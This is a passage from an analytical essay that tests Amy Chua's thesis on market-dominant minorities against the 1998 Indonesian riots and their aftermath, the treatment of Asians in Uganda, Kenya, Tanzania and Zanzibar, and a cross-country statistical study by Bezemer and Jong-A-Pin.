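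In July the government appointed a joint fact-finding team with members from the army, the police, several ministries and human rights groups. It worked for three months. A year later the national commission on violence against women reprinted the team's summary in Komnas Perempuan's *Temuan Tim Gabungan Pencari Fakta Peristiwa Kerusuhan Mei 1998* (1999). The team could not settle on a single number of deaths and instead listed the counts that different bodies had given it. Together with the human rights commission's figure, the counts for Jakarta are:

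| Who counted | Deaths in Jakarta |
|---|---|
| Team of Volunteers for Humanity | 1,217, of which 1,190 by fire |
| National Commission on Human Rights | 1,188 |
| Jakarta military command | 463 |
| Jakarta police | 451 |
| City government | 288 |

The team explains the gap by saying that residents removed many bodies before any official arrived to count them. This makes the higher figures more believable.

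Most of the dead were ordinary people who burned to death, often inside malls that instigators had urged them to enter. The team does not give their ethnicity, but crowds from the surrounding neighbourhoods must have come mostly from the majority, so most of those who died were probably poor, non-Chinese Indonesians. The Chinese lost the most property, and Chinese women suffered most of the sexual violence. Prospect's essay, which includes Indonesia among its examples of violence aimed at eliminating a rich minority, mentions 2,000 deaths without making clear that most of the dead were probably not Chinese.

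The team verified 85 cases of sexual violence, of which it classed 52 as rape, 14 as rape with assault, 10 as sexual assault and 9 as sexual harassment. Many were gang rapes, and most took place in front of other people. The Jakarta Post (2014) reports that the volunteers counted 152 rape victims, 20 of whom died. The team's count is lower because it accepted only cases it could check, and fear and shame kept many victims and their families silent.

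### What the army did

Witnesses in many parts of Jakarta described the same sequence. A crowd gathered, often because of a rumour. A small group of fit young men whom nobody knew arrived by truck or motorcycle, some in incomplete school uniforms, and burned tyres or shouted slogans. They broke into the first buildings, urged the crowd to loot, set fires and left without taking anything. At a shopping centre in Klender, in east Jakarta, witnesses saw dozens of youths with jerrycans climb out of a truck and later leave in it. The volunteers who collected these accounts also heard that gangs, and in some places soldiers or police, had demanded between 2 million and 80 million rupiah from shop owners for protection.

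The fact-finding team accepted much of this. It found members of the security forces among the instigators in Jakarta, Medan and Solo, and in Solo it reported men wearing the camouflage and red berets of the army's special forces. Elsewhere, troops stood by. The team blamed Jakarta's operational commander, Major General Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, for failing in his duty. It also asked the government to investigate a meeting on 14 May at the headquarters of Prabowo, who commanded the army's strategic reserve. Prabowo has always denied any part in the riots.

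The team found different patterns in different places. The riots in Surabaya and Lampung were small, local and largely spontaneous. In Jakarta, it reported a "missing link" between the struggle at the top and the crowds in the street, and it could not tell whether anyone had planned the rapes. Indonesia at Melbourne calls the violence "undeniably state-sponsored and orchestrated", which is a stronger claim than the team's evidence supports. Good evidence shows that organized groups began the violence at many sites, but it is still unknown who sent them and why.

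Panggabean and Smith (2011), in *Explaining Anti-Chinese Riots in Late 20th Century Indonesia*, compared four cities and found anti-Chinese riots only where the authorities had failed to limit how and where students protested. They argue that security forces in those cities used riots to shift attention from students demanding reform to mobs attacking the Chinese. Resentment of the Chinese existed across the country, so it cannot explain why riots broke out in some cities and not others, but the handling of student protests might. Four cities are a small sample, though, and security forces that could not control student protests may also have been too weak to stop riots they did not want.

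Rivalry within the armed forces may also have played a part. Writenet describes a split between officers loyal to Prabowo and those around the armed forces commander, General Wiranto, and reports that many analysts suspected "adventurist elements" in the military of planning the Trisakti shootings. The fact-finding team thought the violence could be seen as an attempt to create an emergency that would call for extraordinary powers. On any of these accounts, soldiers acted for reasons unrelated to Chinese wealth. But the instigators could not have burned 40 shopping centres alone. They relied on thousands of people willing to loot and on the belief, which the regime had encouraged for months, that the Chinese had caused the crisis.

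### Riots before elections

Rioters burned shops in Jakarta on 13 to 15 May 1998, before voters had gained any power. This timing does not fit Chua's claim in Prospect that in Indonesia, as in Rwanda and Yugoslavia, democratization "released long-suppressed hatreds" against a prosperous minority. Suharto resigned on 21 May, after his cabinet and the army had deserted him, and handed power to his vice-president, B. J. Habibie. Habibie then freed political prisoners and eased censorship, and Indonesia held its first free election in 44 years on 7 June 1999.

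Chua's best answer is that democratization had begun before the law changed. Writenet's earlier report on Indonesia, from the spring of 1998, describes a political transition well under way in 1997. Students, unions and religious leaders were demanding democracy, and the regime knew that it might lose. On this view, the prospect of elections was enough to destabilize the country. The Trisakti students died in a protest for reform, and without such protests, the security forces in Panggabean and Smith's account would have had no reason to create a distraction.

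This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the mechanism in Chua's thesis with another. In her model, politicians court a newly powerful majority by attacking the minority. In May 1998 the people suspected of organizing violence belonged to a regime that stood to lose from democracy. Her second kind of backlash, against democracy itself, does not cover this case either, because there the ruler protects the minority in return for money. Suharto had kept that bargain with the Chinese for thirty years, but it failed to protect them in May 1998. Ginsburg's suggestion that any uncertain transition is dangerous fits the events better, as does the scapegoating model, in which a threatened ruler lets the crowd take the minority's property. But that strategy should have kept Suharto in office, and he lost power within a week.

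### Chinese Indonesians under democracy

The years after 1998 are a fairer test of Chua's model, because from 1999 Indonesia met most of its conditions. Markets were open, most people were poor, courts were weak and parties competed for the votes of the majority. The economy had shrunk by more than a tenth in 1998, and that summer Writenet warned that further anti-Chinese riots were likely, though on a smaller scale than those in Jakarta.

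Small attacks on Chinese shops and places of worship continued for a few months. In the two decades after 1998, violence that could be called anti-Chinese was minimal and local, and it usually concerned places of worship, according to Indonesia at Melbourne. The change of regime did endanger minorities, but the Chinese, the richest of them, were not the main victims of the large-scale ethnic violence that broke out elsewhere. Thousands died in fighting between Christians and Muslims in the Moluccas from 1999 to 2002. In 2001, Dayaks in Central Kalimantan killed about 500 migrants from the island of Madura, a mostly poor group, and drove out tens of thousands.

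Prospect's essay also cites as evidence the roughly $58 billion of Chinese assets that the government that followed Suharto nationalized. Most of this was a bank rescue. When depositors panicked in 1997 and 1998, the central bank lent huge sums to private banks, many of them Chinese-owned. A state agency founded in January 1998, while Suharto was still president, then took over failed banks and collected companies from owners who could not repay. The Salim Group surrendered its bank and shares in about 100 companies. The agency sold what it had collected for much less than the owners owed, so taxpayers bore a large part of the loss. Handing over a company to settle a debt is not expropriation in the usual sense, and several tycoons rebuilt their fortunes.

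Elected governments meanwhile removed most of Suharto's discriminatory rules. In 1998 Habibie told officials to stop classifying citizens as indigenous or non-indigenous. Abdurrahman Wahid, who became president in 1999, lifted the ban on Chinese customs in public, and his successor Megawati Sukarnoputri made Chinese New Year a national holiday. The 2006 citizenship law defined an indigenous Indonesian as anyone who was a citizen from birth and had never chosen another nationality. This made most Chinese Indonesians legally indigenous, so officials no longer had grounds to demand the special certificate, though some still asked for it.

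Chua could explain the calm in two ways. Legal limits on the majority may have become stronger, so that her sixth condition no longer held. But the majority's own representatives passed these reforms, which is the opposite of what her fifth condition implies. Alternatively, the return of economic growth may have reduced the anger of the poor. That is plausible, so the Indonesian record cannot show what voters would do to the Chinese in another collapse like that of 1998. A third possible explanation is the army's withdrawal from politics. If soldiers had organized or permitted most of the earlier violence, it could have declined without any change in what people thought of the Chinese.

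### The campaign against Ahok

In 2014 Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, a Christian of Chinese descent known as Ahok, became governor of Jakarta when his superior, Joko Widodo, was elected president. He was blunt, and polls showed that most residents approved of his work. He also evicted thousands of poor families from riverbanks and supported a plan by large developers, some of them Chinese-owned, to build on artificial islands in Jakarta Bay.

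In September 2016 Ahok told an audience not to let anyone deceive them with a verse of the Koran that some clerics interpret as forbidding Muslims to choose non-Muslim leaders. An edited video of the speech spread online. Islamist groups accused him of blasphemy, and on 2 December hundreds of thousands of people filled the centre of Jakarta to demand his arrest. Ahok led the first round of the election in February 2017 with 43 percent. He lost the second round to Anies Baswedan in April, taking 42 percent, and in May a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

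The campaign against Ahok is the clearest Indonesian example of politicians benefiting from hostility to a Chinese candidate in a free election. Some protesters shouted anti-Chinese slogans, but the organizers' main complaint was religious. The verse used against Ahok would also have applied to a Christian from another ethnic group, but not to a Chinese Muslim. Evictions gave some poor voters a practical reason to oppose him. The outcome was much milder than Chua's model suggests. About two in five voters in a city with a large Muslim majority chose a Chinese Christian after months of agitation. There was some looting near Ahok's neighbourhood in November 2016, but crowds did not burn Chinese districts, and the new governor did not confiscate Chinese businesses.

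Legal equality did not guarantee equal treatment. In July 2016, a mob attacked several Buddhist temples in the Sumatran town of Tanjung Balai after a Chinese Buddhist woman complained about the volume of a mosque's loudspeaker. Two years later, a court sentenced her to 18 months in prison for blasphemy, a longer term than any of the rioters received.

### The denial of the rapes and the unrest of August 2025

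Some people who were prominent in 1998 now govern Indonesia. Prabowo won the 2024 presidential election. He made Sjafrie defence minister and Fadli Zon culture minister, in charge of a new official history of the country. In June 2025 Fadli called the mass rapes of 1998 a rumour and said there was no proof of them. Human rights groups and people who had worked with the victims demanded an apology. Fadli replied that he had questioned the word "mass" and did not deny that sexual violence had occurred.

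The evidence from 1998 is better than he implied. Of the 52 rapes that the fact-finding team verified, 15 rested on victims' own statements or doctors' examinations, and 37 on the accounts of relatives, witnesses, psychologists, clergy and counsellors. Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (1998) carries a report from December of that year in which the state secretary, Akbar Tanjung, said the government's own checks had also found 52 rapes, along with 24 more that involved other violence, compared with the team's 14. The government had therefore confirmed within seven months that the rapes happened. Tanjung denied that anyone had organized them, and that question remains open.

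Two months after Fadli's remarks, Indonesia had its most serious unrest in years. Protests began in Jakarta on 25 August 2025 over a housing allowance for members of parliament worth about ten times the city's minimum wage. On 28 August a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a young motorcycle-taxi driver, and riots spread to many cities. At least ten people died. Many Chinese Indonesians feared a repeat of the 1998 violence, and some closed their shops or left for Singapore.

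The crowds burned regional parliaments and police posts, and they looted the homes of several members of parliament and of the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, who is Javanese. Warnings of attacks on the Chinese circulated online, but no wave of attacks followed. People were angry about low wages and the privileges of a rich elite, and they blamed politicians. Prabowo withdrew some of the allowances, though he also spoke of treason and terrorism. The comparison with 1998 has limits, because the currency had not collapsed, food was available and the security forces remained under a single command. Even so, this was a violent protest about inequality in a democracy, and the protesters did not blame the Chinese families who still owned many of the largest companies.

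## East Africa: the Indian minority in Uganda, Kenya, Tanzania and Zanzibar

Uganda, Kenya, Tanganyika and Zanzibar were all under British control until the early 1960s, and each had a small Indian minority that ran much of its trade. By the end of 1972, Uganda had expelled almost its whole Indian community, and Kenya had pushed out many Indian shopkeepers through licensing. Thousands of Indians had fled a revolution in Zanzibar. Tanganyika and Zanzibar had joined to form Tanzania, whose government had nationalized buildings that belonged mostly to Indians. The four communities had similar origins and occupations, so their different fates probably resulted more from politics than from anything the Indians did.

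People in the region call anyone whose family came from India or Pakistan "Asian". About 32,000 labourers from the subcontinent built a railway inland from the coast around 1900. Most of them went home, but traders followed, mainly from Gujarat, and opened shops along the line. *The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1984) describes how colonial law protected these traders from African competition. Africans in Uganda could not own a cotton ginnery, and ordinances discouraged banks from lending to them. A 1938 law limited Asian trade in the countryside, supposedly to help Africans, but it strengthened the Asians' hold on the towns.

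The income gap was still very wide after independence. In Kenya in 1968, four in five African men with formal jobs earned less than £240 a year, while almost nine in ten Asian men earned £720 or more. Europeans earned more still. A church study that year listed Kenya's 50 leading company directors, of whom 38 were European, 7 Indian and 5 African. But an African was much more likely to deal with an Asian shopkeeper or clerk than with a European director.

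### The boycott in Buganda

In 1952 Uganda had 11,634 licensed African traders and 4,809 Asian ones, but the Africans did only a third as much business. Four-fifths of all licensed traders worked in Buganda, the kingdom at the centre of the country. In February 1959 Augustine Kamya, a 29-year-old tradesman, joined several Buganda politicians in a campaign to end British rule, strengthen the kings and give Africans control of trade. He told Africans to stop entering non-African shops.

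The historian Edgar Taylor's *1959 and 1972*, published in Awaaz Magazine, describes how Kamya's supporters enforced the boycott. Some stood outside Asian shops and wrote down who went in. Others sent death threats to African traders who stocked goods from Asian wholesalers, and there were hundreds of cases of arson and crop-slashing. The British banned the movement and imprisoned Kamya, but the boycott lasted more than a year. It cost the government £600,000 in tax revenue in the first six months and drove many Asian families out of the villages. African businessmen took over small trading centres and transport services, but about 10,000 African workers lost their jobs.

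The boycott is the clearest East African case of rivalry in trade. It supports Horowitz's claim that customers tolerate foreign traders, because the organizers had to frighten customers into staying away. One newspaper that backed the boycott kept running advertisements for the boycotted goods. Close ties with Africans still did not protect individual traders. Taj Kassam had moved to rural Gomba at 16, spoke fluent Luganda, provided a free ambulance service and supplied several dozen African-run shops, but his friends and customers withdrew and he had to leave.

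The boycott's timing gives Chua some support. A committee was considering wider voting rights for Africans, and around 15,000 people gathered to hear speakers attack both British rule and the unequal economy. But Kamya and his allies were not trying to win the votes of Uganda's majority. Many people in Buganda feared that national elections would weaken their king. Milton Obote, who led Uganda to independence in 1962, had been one of the boycott's harshest critics.

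### Obote's licensing laws

Obote's support came mostly from the north. In *The Asian Question* (2022), Mahmood Mamdani, a political scientist whom Uganda expelled in 1972, argues that hostility from Buganda's landlords and officials pushed Obote into an economic alliance with Asian merchants and manufacturers. The alliance did not protect small traders. In 1969 Obote's government passed a licensing law that restricted trade by non-citizens, and it soon required them to have permits for every kind of work. In *Claiming Kabale*, Taylor found that small-town traders used the licensing law in their own local struggles over urban space, which policymakers had not intended.

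In May 1970 Obote announced that the state would take a 60 percent stake in the country's most important companies. According to the CIA's *Nationalization in Uganda*, about 60 of the firms were mostly Asian-owned and had no real choice but to accept. Most companies still expected to make a profit, partly because the state lacked managers of its own.

These measures are weak evidence about democracy. Voters had once put Obote in office, but he had suspended the constitution in 1966, and Uganda had held no national election since 1962. His government was still willing to bargain. About 12,000 Asians had applied for Ugandan citizenship, but officials had stopped processing their applications. In 1970 Obote offered to speed them up if Britain would admit more of its own passport holders from Uganda. The two governments were close to an agreement when the army commander, Idi Amin, seized power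 in January 1971.

### Amin's expulsion order

Amin ordered a count of the Asian population in October 1971 and made people put their thumbprints on the forms, as Africans had done under colonial rule. In December he summoned Asian leaders and accused their community of corruption, cheating and keeping apart from Africans. On 4 August 1972 he announced that all Asians must leave within 90 days. He later said citizens could stay, but officials withdrew the papers of about 15,000 people who claimed citizenship, and soldiers frightened most of the other citizens into leaving.

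Estimates of the number expelled range from about 45,000 to more than 76,000, but a figure near 50,000 is the most convincing. The 1969 census counted 74,308 Asians, but many left over the next three years. Tandon and Raphael's list of arrivals abroad adds up to about 50,000, including 27,140 in Britain, 10,000 in India, 6,000 in Canada and 4,000 in United Nations camps. Emigrants could take only £55 in cash. By 1980, Uganda had about 430 Indians, according to Indian government figures.

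The government seized 5,655 firms, farms and estates, as well as houses and cars, and gave nearly all the businesses to individuals. Soldiers and local businesspeople shared most of the property, according to the Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda's economy*. Mamdani calls the expulsion a well-organized theft, in which the army stopped ordinary soldiers from looting so that the goods would go to officers. Amin's soldiers murdered Kamya, who had lobbied for African traders after the coup, before he could benefit.

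Ugandans called the new owners *mafuta mingi*, Swahili for "plenty of fat". Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* reports that most of them failed, partly because they lacked business experience. Aliran's *Idi Amin's expulsion of Asians in 1972 devastated Uganda's economy* says that GDP fell 5 percent between 1972 and 1975, and that manufacturing output fell from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979.

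The expulsion does not account for all of this decline. By 1979 Uganda had also suffered several more years of misrule, a rise in the world price of oil and a war with Tanzania. Amin called his campaign to put the economy in African hands an "economic war", and its officials punished African traders for overcharging and hoarding. The historian Derek Peterson (2022) argues in *Idi Amin's 'economic war'* that this campaign victimized Africans as much as Asians.

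The effect on tax revenue is harder to measure. Both The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* and Nation's *Years after exile, Ugandan Indians regain status of economic pillars* give the usual figure of about 90 percent for the Asian share. This is hard to believe, because the government also taxed the coffee and cotton that African farmers grew for export. The figure may include import duties that Asian firms passed on to African customers through higher prices. Even so, the loss was probably large, since the much smaller disruption of 1959 had been expensive.

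Amin had no election to win, so competition for votes cannot explain his decision to expel Uganda's Asians in 1972. He had recently seized power and needed support, which explains the timing better than inequality does, since inequality had existed for decades. *Disciplining Citizens and Commodities* places the expulsion within his government's promise to transform the economy, a promise on which its claim to legitimacy depended. Inequality, which Jamal (1976) links with the expulsion in *Asians in Uganda, 1880–1972*, does help to explain why the order was popular. When Mamdani returned after Amin's fall, most of the Ugandans he asked objected only to how Amin had carried out the expulsion.

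This fits scapegoating in the ordinary sense. It fits the formal model less well, because no crowd was about to revolt and the government itself did the robbing. Much of the property went to soldiers, who were the people best able to overthrow Amin. A new dictator's need to reward his army explains this better than pressure from the poor majority does. Rivalry in trade meant that there were people willing to take the shops and a familiar justification for giving them out, but the leader of the boycott had died before the government did so.

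### The return of property

Amin issued decrees on compensation, but claims were still unsettled in 1984. After Obote returned to power in 1980, his government passed a law to give back the property. Only about 2,000 people accepted his invitation to return, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kenya's Asians* (1986). Most owners who recovered property did so under Yoweri Museveni, who took power in 1986 and wanted foreign investment.

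The richest owners benefited most. Mamdani says that several hundred owners of large properties returned to reclaim them, but few small owners did. Unscrupulous lawyers sought out small owners in Britain and Canada, hoping to gain legal control of their property. Good Governance Africa reports an Indian Association estimate that 90 percent of the Indians now in Uganda are newcomers. Asians make up less than 1 percent of the population, but an estimate in Nation puts their share of tax revenue at up to 65 percent. That figure deserves the same caution as the older one, but few people doubt that Asians are again prominent in business.

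Uganda's Asians regained their lead when the economy reopened, which suggests that they were market-dominant in Chua's sense. But the government also helped them by returning factories to the families that had owned them, and Mamdani writes that Museveni gave Asian investors privileges that local businesspeople lacked.

Since the 1990s Uganda has had elections, open markets and a poor majority, so Chua's model would predict a backlash against Indians, and there has been some. In April 2007, a protest in Kampala against a plan to give part of the Mabira forest to the Indian-owned Mehta sugar company turned into an attack on Indians, and a crowd killed a man named Devang Rawal. *Despite Dislocations* counts that year among several moments of hostility to Indians since 1897. In 2016 Museveni complained of unfair competition from Indian and Chinese shopkeepers. There has been no second expulsion,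 but Museveni has been in power throughout, so nobody knows how a government that had to compete harder for votes would behave.

### Kenya's licences and the looting of 1982

Kenya's government set out to create an African business class. Under laws passed in 1967, non-citizens needed permits to work and could sell only certain goods in certain places. Small Asian shopkeepers were forced out first, while large Asian companies found partners among African politicians and senior officials. When African owners could not make a profit from the shops they had taken over, they often invited the previous owners back.

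These laws are a good example of a mild form of Chua's backlash against markets. The government took licences from people who had not become citizens, but it did not seize the property of the whole community. Kenya had an elected government, a capitalist economy and an opposition party, and politicians gave African traders an advantage they had not won through competition. Rivalry in trade explains the same facts at least as well, and it also explains why the laws hurt small shopkeepers more than rich industrialists.

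President Daniel arap Moi, who took office in 1978, at first favoured Asian businessmen. According to *Minority rule, majority hate*, Chaulia's review of Chua's book, Chua describes a network of deals between Moi and a small group of these businessmen. In 1982, when staple foods became scarce and expensive, Moi publicly blamed the Asians. On 1 August that year, members of the air force tried to overthrow him. Soldiers forced open Asian shops in Nairobi, and crowds from the slums emptied them while leaving many African-owned shops alone. Looters also raped Asian women and girls. The journalist Rashid Mughal defended his family with a hockey stick while hundreds of people stripped his house, including the bathroom fixtures.

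The Christian Science Monitor put the damage at $100 million, about 90 percent of it suffered by Asians. The government counted 159 deaths, while other estimates range from 600 to 1,800, according to Charles Hornsby, a historian of Kenya. These figures cover all deaths in the coup attempt, with no separate count for Asians.

Moi's accusations were scapegoating, as Bramoullé and Morault say, but the looting happened when he had briefly lost control of the capital. In their model a crowd attacks either the ruler or the minority, whereas in Nairobi rebels attacked Moi while looters attacked Asian businesses. Moi survived because the army stayed loyal, and he then set up a committee to help the looted businesses recover. His earlier speeches may have encouraged looters to target Asian shops, but the breakdown of order gave them the opportunity. Democratization was not the cause, because Kenya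 had become a one-party state by law two months earlier.

Moi kept using the issue after the coup attempt. In 1986 he urged Africans to take control of the economy, and a member of parliament complained that some streets in Nairobi looked like Bombay. Kenya legalized opposition parties in 1991. In the mid-1990s Kenneth Matiba, who had come second in the 1992 presidential election, told Asians to leave the country. A recent scandal also gave voters reason to be angry. The government had paid an Asian businessman's company huge subsidies for gold and diamond exports that mostly did not exist.

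Chua's model correctly predicts that a politician competing for votes would attack the Asians, but neither expulsion nor mass confiscation followed. The worst violence of the 1990s was in Kenya's Rift Valley, where about 1,500 people died between 1991 and 1993. The main victims were Kikuyu and other farmers whom Moi's supporters expected to vote for the opposition. A parliamentary inquiry implicated politicians close to Moi, so the killings look more like a ruler's attempt to survive an election than a response to demands from the majority, even though Chua could count the Kikuyu as another market-dominant minority.

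In July 2017, shortly before another election, President Uhuru Kenyatta's government recognized Asians as Kenya's 44th tribe. Decades earlier, Tandon and Raphael had asked why Asians could not become a recognized tribe alongside the Kikuyu and Luo, but had seen little chance of it. Uganda's 1995 constitution lists the country's indigenous groups and leaves Asians out. Because Kenya had only about 47,000 citizens of Asian descent, recognition took little away from other groups. It could not by itself protect Asian shops from looters, but it gave official support to the claim that a person could be both Asian and Kenyan.

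### Tanzania's nationalized buildings

On the mainland, Julius Nyerere had fought to open his nationalist party to all races, and an Asian politician, Amir Jamal, became finance minister. Nyerere committed Tanzania to socialism in 1967, and the state took over banks, insurance, wholesale trade and much of industry. On 22 April 1971 it also took every rented building worth at least 100,000 shillings, then about £5,800. The law targeted landlords as a class, but most landlords in the towns were Asian. Emigration had already reduced the Asian population from 88,700 at independence to about 52,000. Many more left after the 1971 law, according to Mesaki and Bapumia in *The Minorities of Indian Origin in Tanzania*.

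Chua inferred ethnic nationalism in Southeast Asia because governments there seized certain industries but left the rest of the market alone. By that test Tanzania's motive was socialism, since the state took over far more of the economy and did not pass it on to African businessmen. Tandon and Raphael explain that the government did not want African capitalists to replace the Asians, because African capitalists would be harder to remove later than foreign traders. Rivalry in trade cannot explain the policy, since it deliberately gave African businessmen so little. Scapegoating is also a poor explanation, because the government used Asian experts to start its nationalized industries. Tanzania was a one-party state, so no opposition party could have pushed Nyerere into the policy by outbidding him.

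The seizures also cast doubt on Chua's advice that minorities protect themselves through visible generosity. Charity may reduce hatred, but it does not exempt donors from a law that applies to everyone who owns a certain kind of property. The Karimjees, a rich trading family, had built schools and medical facilities for the poor, and one of them had been speaker of the Tanzanian parliament. They still lost many properties on the mainland and in Zanzibar, according to *Asians in Tanzania* (Puri, 2013), though the business later recovered.

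### The revolution in Zanzibar

Zanzibar consists mainly of two islands, Unguja and Pemba, and its economy depended on exporting cloves. Sheriff (2001), in *Race and Class in the Politics of Zanzibar*, shows that its Arabs and Indians each belonged to several classes. In the 1920s, even on Unguja, only about 10 percent of Arab clove growers owned large plantations, and most of the others were small or middling farmers. Many Indians were small shopkeepers or clerks. The usual description of Arabs as landowners, Indians as merchants and Africans as poor workers was therefore misleading.

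Zanzibar held its last elections before independence in 1963. The Afro-Shirazi Party, whose support came largely from African workers and poor farmers, won 54 percent of the vote but only 13 of the 31 seats. It won two seats on Pemba by huge margins and narrowly lost four others. Two allied parties, backed by many Arabs and a large part of the indigenous African population, won the other 18 seats with 46 percent of the vote and formed the government. Britain left in December, and armed rebels overthrew the government on 12 January 1964.

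Estimates of the dead range from 3,000 to more than 11,000. An American consular official calculated that about 5,000 people died, most of them Arabs. Rebels killed whole families of poor shopkeepers who had recently migrated from Oman and lived in the countryside, while most of the Arabs with large estates lived in Zanzibar town. More than 10,000 Indians fled to the mainland. The new rulers divided the large estates into three-acre plots for landless farmers and made trade a state monopoly. In April they introduced rules that deprived some 7,000 Asians of their nationality.

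Zanzibar is the East African case closest to Chua's thesis, since it combined competitive elections, a poor majority, confiscation and mass killing. Electoral competition clearly increased the danger. Riots after an election in June 1961 killed 69 people, most of them poor Arab shopkeepers. But in Chua's model the majority wins power and uses it against the minority, whereas in Zanzibar the party with the most votes lost the election and rebels overthrew the elected government. If seats had been proportional to votes, that party might have taken office peacefully, although it might then have seized the estates by law.

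Markets explain less of the backlash in Zanzibar. Indian merchants had been in decline since the colonial partition cut Zanzibar off from mainland trade, and in the 1930s British officials tried to push them out of the clove business. Many Arab landowners were also in decline. The sultan was an Arab, so some of the anger was at a ruling minority rather than a commercial one.

Conditions on Pemba support the idea that social ties protect a minority. Arabs and indigenous Africans there often intermarried and shared interests as small farmers, and Sheriff writes that the violence came from Unguja. But Pemba's land was also more evenly divided, so the effect of intermarriage cannot be separated from that of greater equality.

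### Passports and the option of leaving

At independence, Asians who did not automatically become citizens of the new East African states had two years to apply. Most waited until the last few months. In 1967 and 1968, between half and two-thirds of Asians in East Africa still had British status. Keeping a British passport was a sensible precaution against expulsion for a minority that had seen the boycott in Buganda and the killings in Zanzibar, but African politicians took the delay as a sign of disloyalty. Some Asians also moved money abroad illegally, for example by overstating the price of imports and having the difference paid into a London account. Both precautions gave politicians new reasons to demand that Asians be expelled.

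Britain then made its citizenship much less reliable as insurance. In 1967, as rumours spread that Britain would restrict entry, 13,600 Asians moved there from East Africa, twice as many as the year before. Another 12,800 arrived in the first two months of 1968, most of them from Kenya. A law that took effect on 1 March ended free entry for British citizens overseas who had no father or grandfather born in Britain. At first Britain admitted only 1,500 families a year under the new rules, and by January 1970 almost 7,000 applications were waiting. Kenya's licensing laws gave people a reason to leave, but so many left at once because they feared the British law.

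People who stayed behind could be trapped, because British passport holders in Uganda could not get work permits there or freely enter Britain. Mamdani estimates that at least 12,000 were sleeping in temples and mosques or crowding into single rooms, and he says they celebrated Amin's order because it forced Britain to admit them. Ugandan citizenship was no safer, since 15,000 people lost their papers.

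Foreign citizenship made expulsion easier for Amin. He could remove a whole community in three months without killing its members or keeping them in camps, because other countries would eventually take them. Britain asked him to extend the deadline and then gave in. In January 1973 its home secretary, Robert Carr, warned that Britain would not accept another mass expulsion. The warning should have made a repeat harder, but it may have had no effect, because Kenya and Tanzania had already chosen slower methods.

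The ability to leave also made the expelled more likely to survive. Mamdani stresses that there was no large-scale loss of life in 1972, and many of those who left later prospered. The poor Arab shopkeepers of rural Zanzibar had little chance to escape when rebels reached their villages. Jha's model predicts that the ability to leave protects a useful supplier but makes a competitor more tempting to attack. East Africa fits this well, since customers might have missed an Asian shopkeeper, but a soldier or trader who wanted his shop also wanted him gone.

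Rich Asians could leave most easily. Those with substantial assets in Britain could enter the country outside the quota, while poorer families waited and used up their savings. After the looting of 1982, more of Kenya's wealthy Asians sent their children to British schools, and some businessmen lived in London while a brother or cousin ran the firm in Nairobi. These ties to Britain made them safer, but also helped politicians who dismissed all Asian Kenyans, including those with no home elsewhere, as "paper citizens".

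## What comparisons across many countries show

Indonesia and East Africa are prominent in Chua's argument partly because so much went wrong there. A researcher who looks only at disasters cannot tell whether rich minorities, elections and open markets are any rarer where no disaster occurred. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin listed 98 countries from Chua's book, 53 of which have a market-dominant minority by her account. Even if these minorities had nothing to do with ethnic violence, one would expect about half of all outbreaks to happen in countries that have one. Many poor countries were also holding new elections and opening their markets in the 1990s, so a good number of disasters would fit the thesis by coincidence.

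A peaceful decade in one country can also be misleading, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose that elections and open markets together raise a rich minority's yearly risk of attack from 2 percent to 8 percent. A country would still have a 43 percent chance of going ten years without an attack, so one peaceful decade in South Africa is weak evidence that the risk did not rise. Peaceful decades in five countries would be stronger evidence, because the chance of all five avoiding an attack is only 1.5 percent at the higher risk, compared with 36 percent at the lower one. But this holds only if the five were chosen without regard to whether they stayed peaceful.

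### The direct test

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin, two economists at the University of Groningen, ran such a test on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003. They compared each country with its own past, so permanent differences between countries could not affect the result, and they adjusted for worldwide changes from year to year. They measured democracy with the Polity project's ratings of governments, which run from -10 to +10, and markets with an index of globalization that combines a country's economic, political and social links with the rest of the world.

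Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin identified market-dominant minorities using Minorities at Risk, a database of ethnic groups that face or benefit from discrimination or that organize politically. The database rates each group's economic position by income, property, higher education and presence in commerce, the professions and official posts. They counted a country as having a market-dominant minority if at least one minority was better off than the majority.

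The key term in Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin's model multiplies democracy, globalization and the presence of a market-dominant minority. Chua's thesis implies a positive coefficient on this three-way interaction, meaning that democracy and globalization make each other more dangerous where such a minority is present. In the preferred version of the model, the coefficient was negative. The table, calculated from their estimates, gives the change in their violence index for each point a country gains on the democracy scale. The index spans 72 points, and the average globalization score is 1.85.

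| | Globalization score of 1 | Globalization score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No market-dominant minority | -0.66 | +1.18 |
| Market-dominant minority | +0.75 | +0.88 |

In countries with a market-dominant minority, globalization made almost no difference to democracy's effect on violence, which Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin could not distinguish from zero. In countries without one, democracy was associated with less violence where globalization was low and more violence where it was high. Chua had argued that combining democracy with globalization was dangerous in countries with such a minority, but the combination was associated with more violence only in countries without one. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin concluded that she "was right for the wrong reasons". Their results were similar when they used Chua's own list of minorities, other measures of democracy, or a sample without the rich countries.

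The effect may exist even though it is hard to distinguish from zero. By these estimates, a ten-point move towards democracy in a country with a rich minority would raise the violence index by about 8 points, which is not trivial. The worldwide result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that markets and elections multiply each other's effects than against the simpler claim that elections are risky for a rich minority.

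Sub-Saharan Africa differed from the rest of the world. Democracy there was associated with more violence in countries with a market-dominant minority, especially where globalization was high, and with less violence in countries without one. This is close to what Chua predicts, and the result held when Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin varied their methods. They did not explain why Africa was different.

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin published the study in 2013 as *Democracy, globalization and ethnic violence*. The abstract reports the same two main findings, support in Africa and none worldwide, but presents the work as a study of Africa from the start. In the 2007 working paper, Africa was one of several subsamples they examined after finding no support worldwide. Examining more subsamples makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance, though the African result was strong and they described few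 other subsamples. The abstract also leaves out the rise in violence in countries without a rich minority, which was the most awkward result for Chua.

### What the test measured

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin knew of no source that counted ethnic violence in every country, so they used two ratings from the *International Country Risk Guide*, a commercial publication. One covers internal conflict, including civil war, terrorism and the threat of a coup, on a scale up to 12. The other covers ethnic tensions, on a scale up to 6. High scores on both mean calm, so they multiplied the two ratings and reversed the sign.

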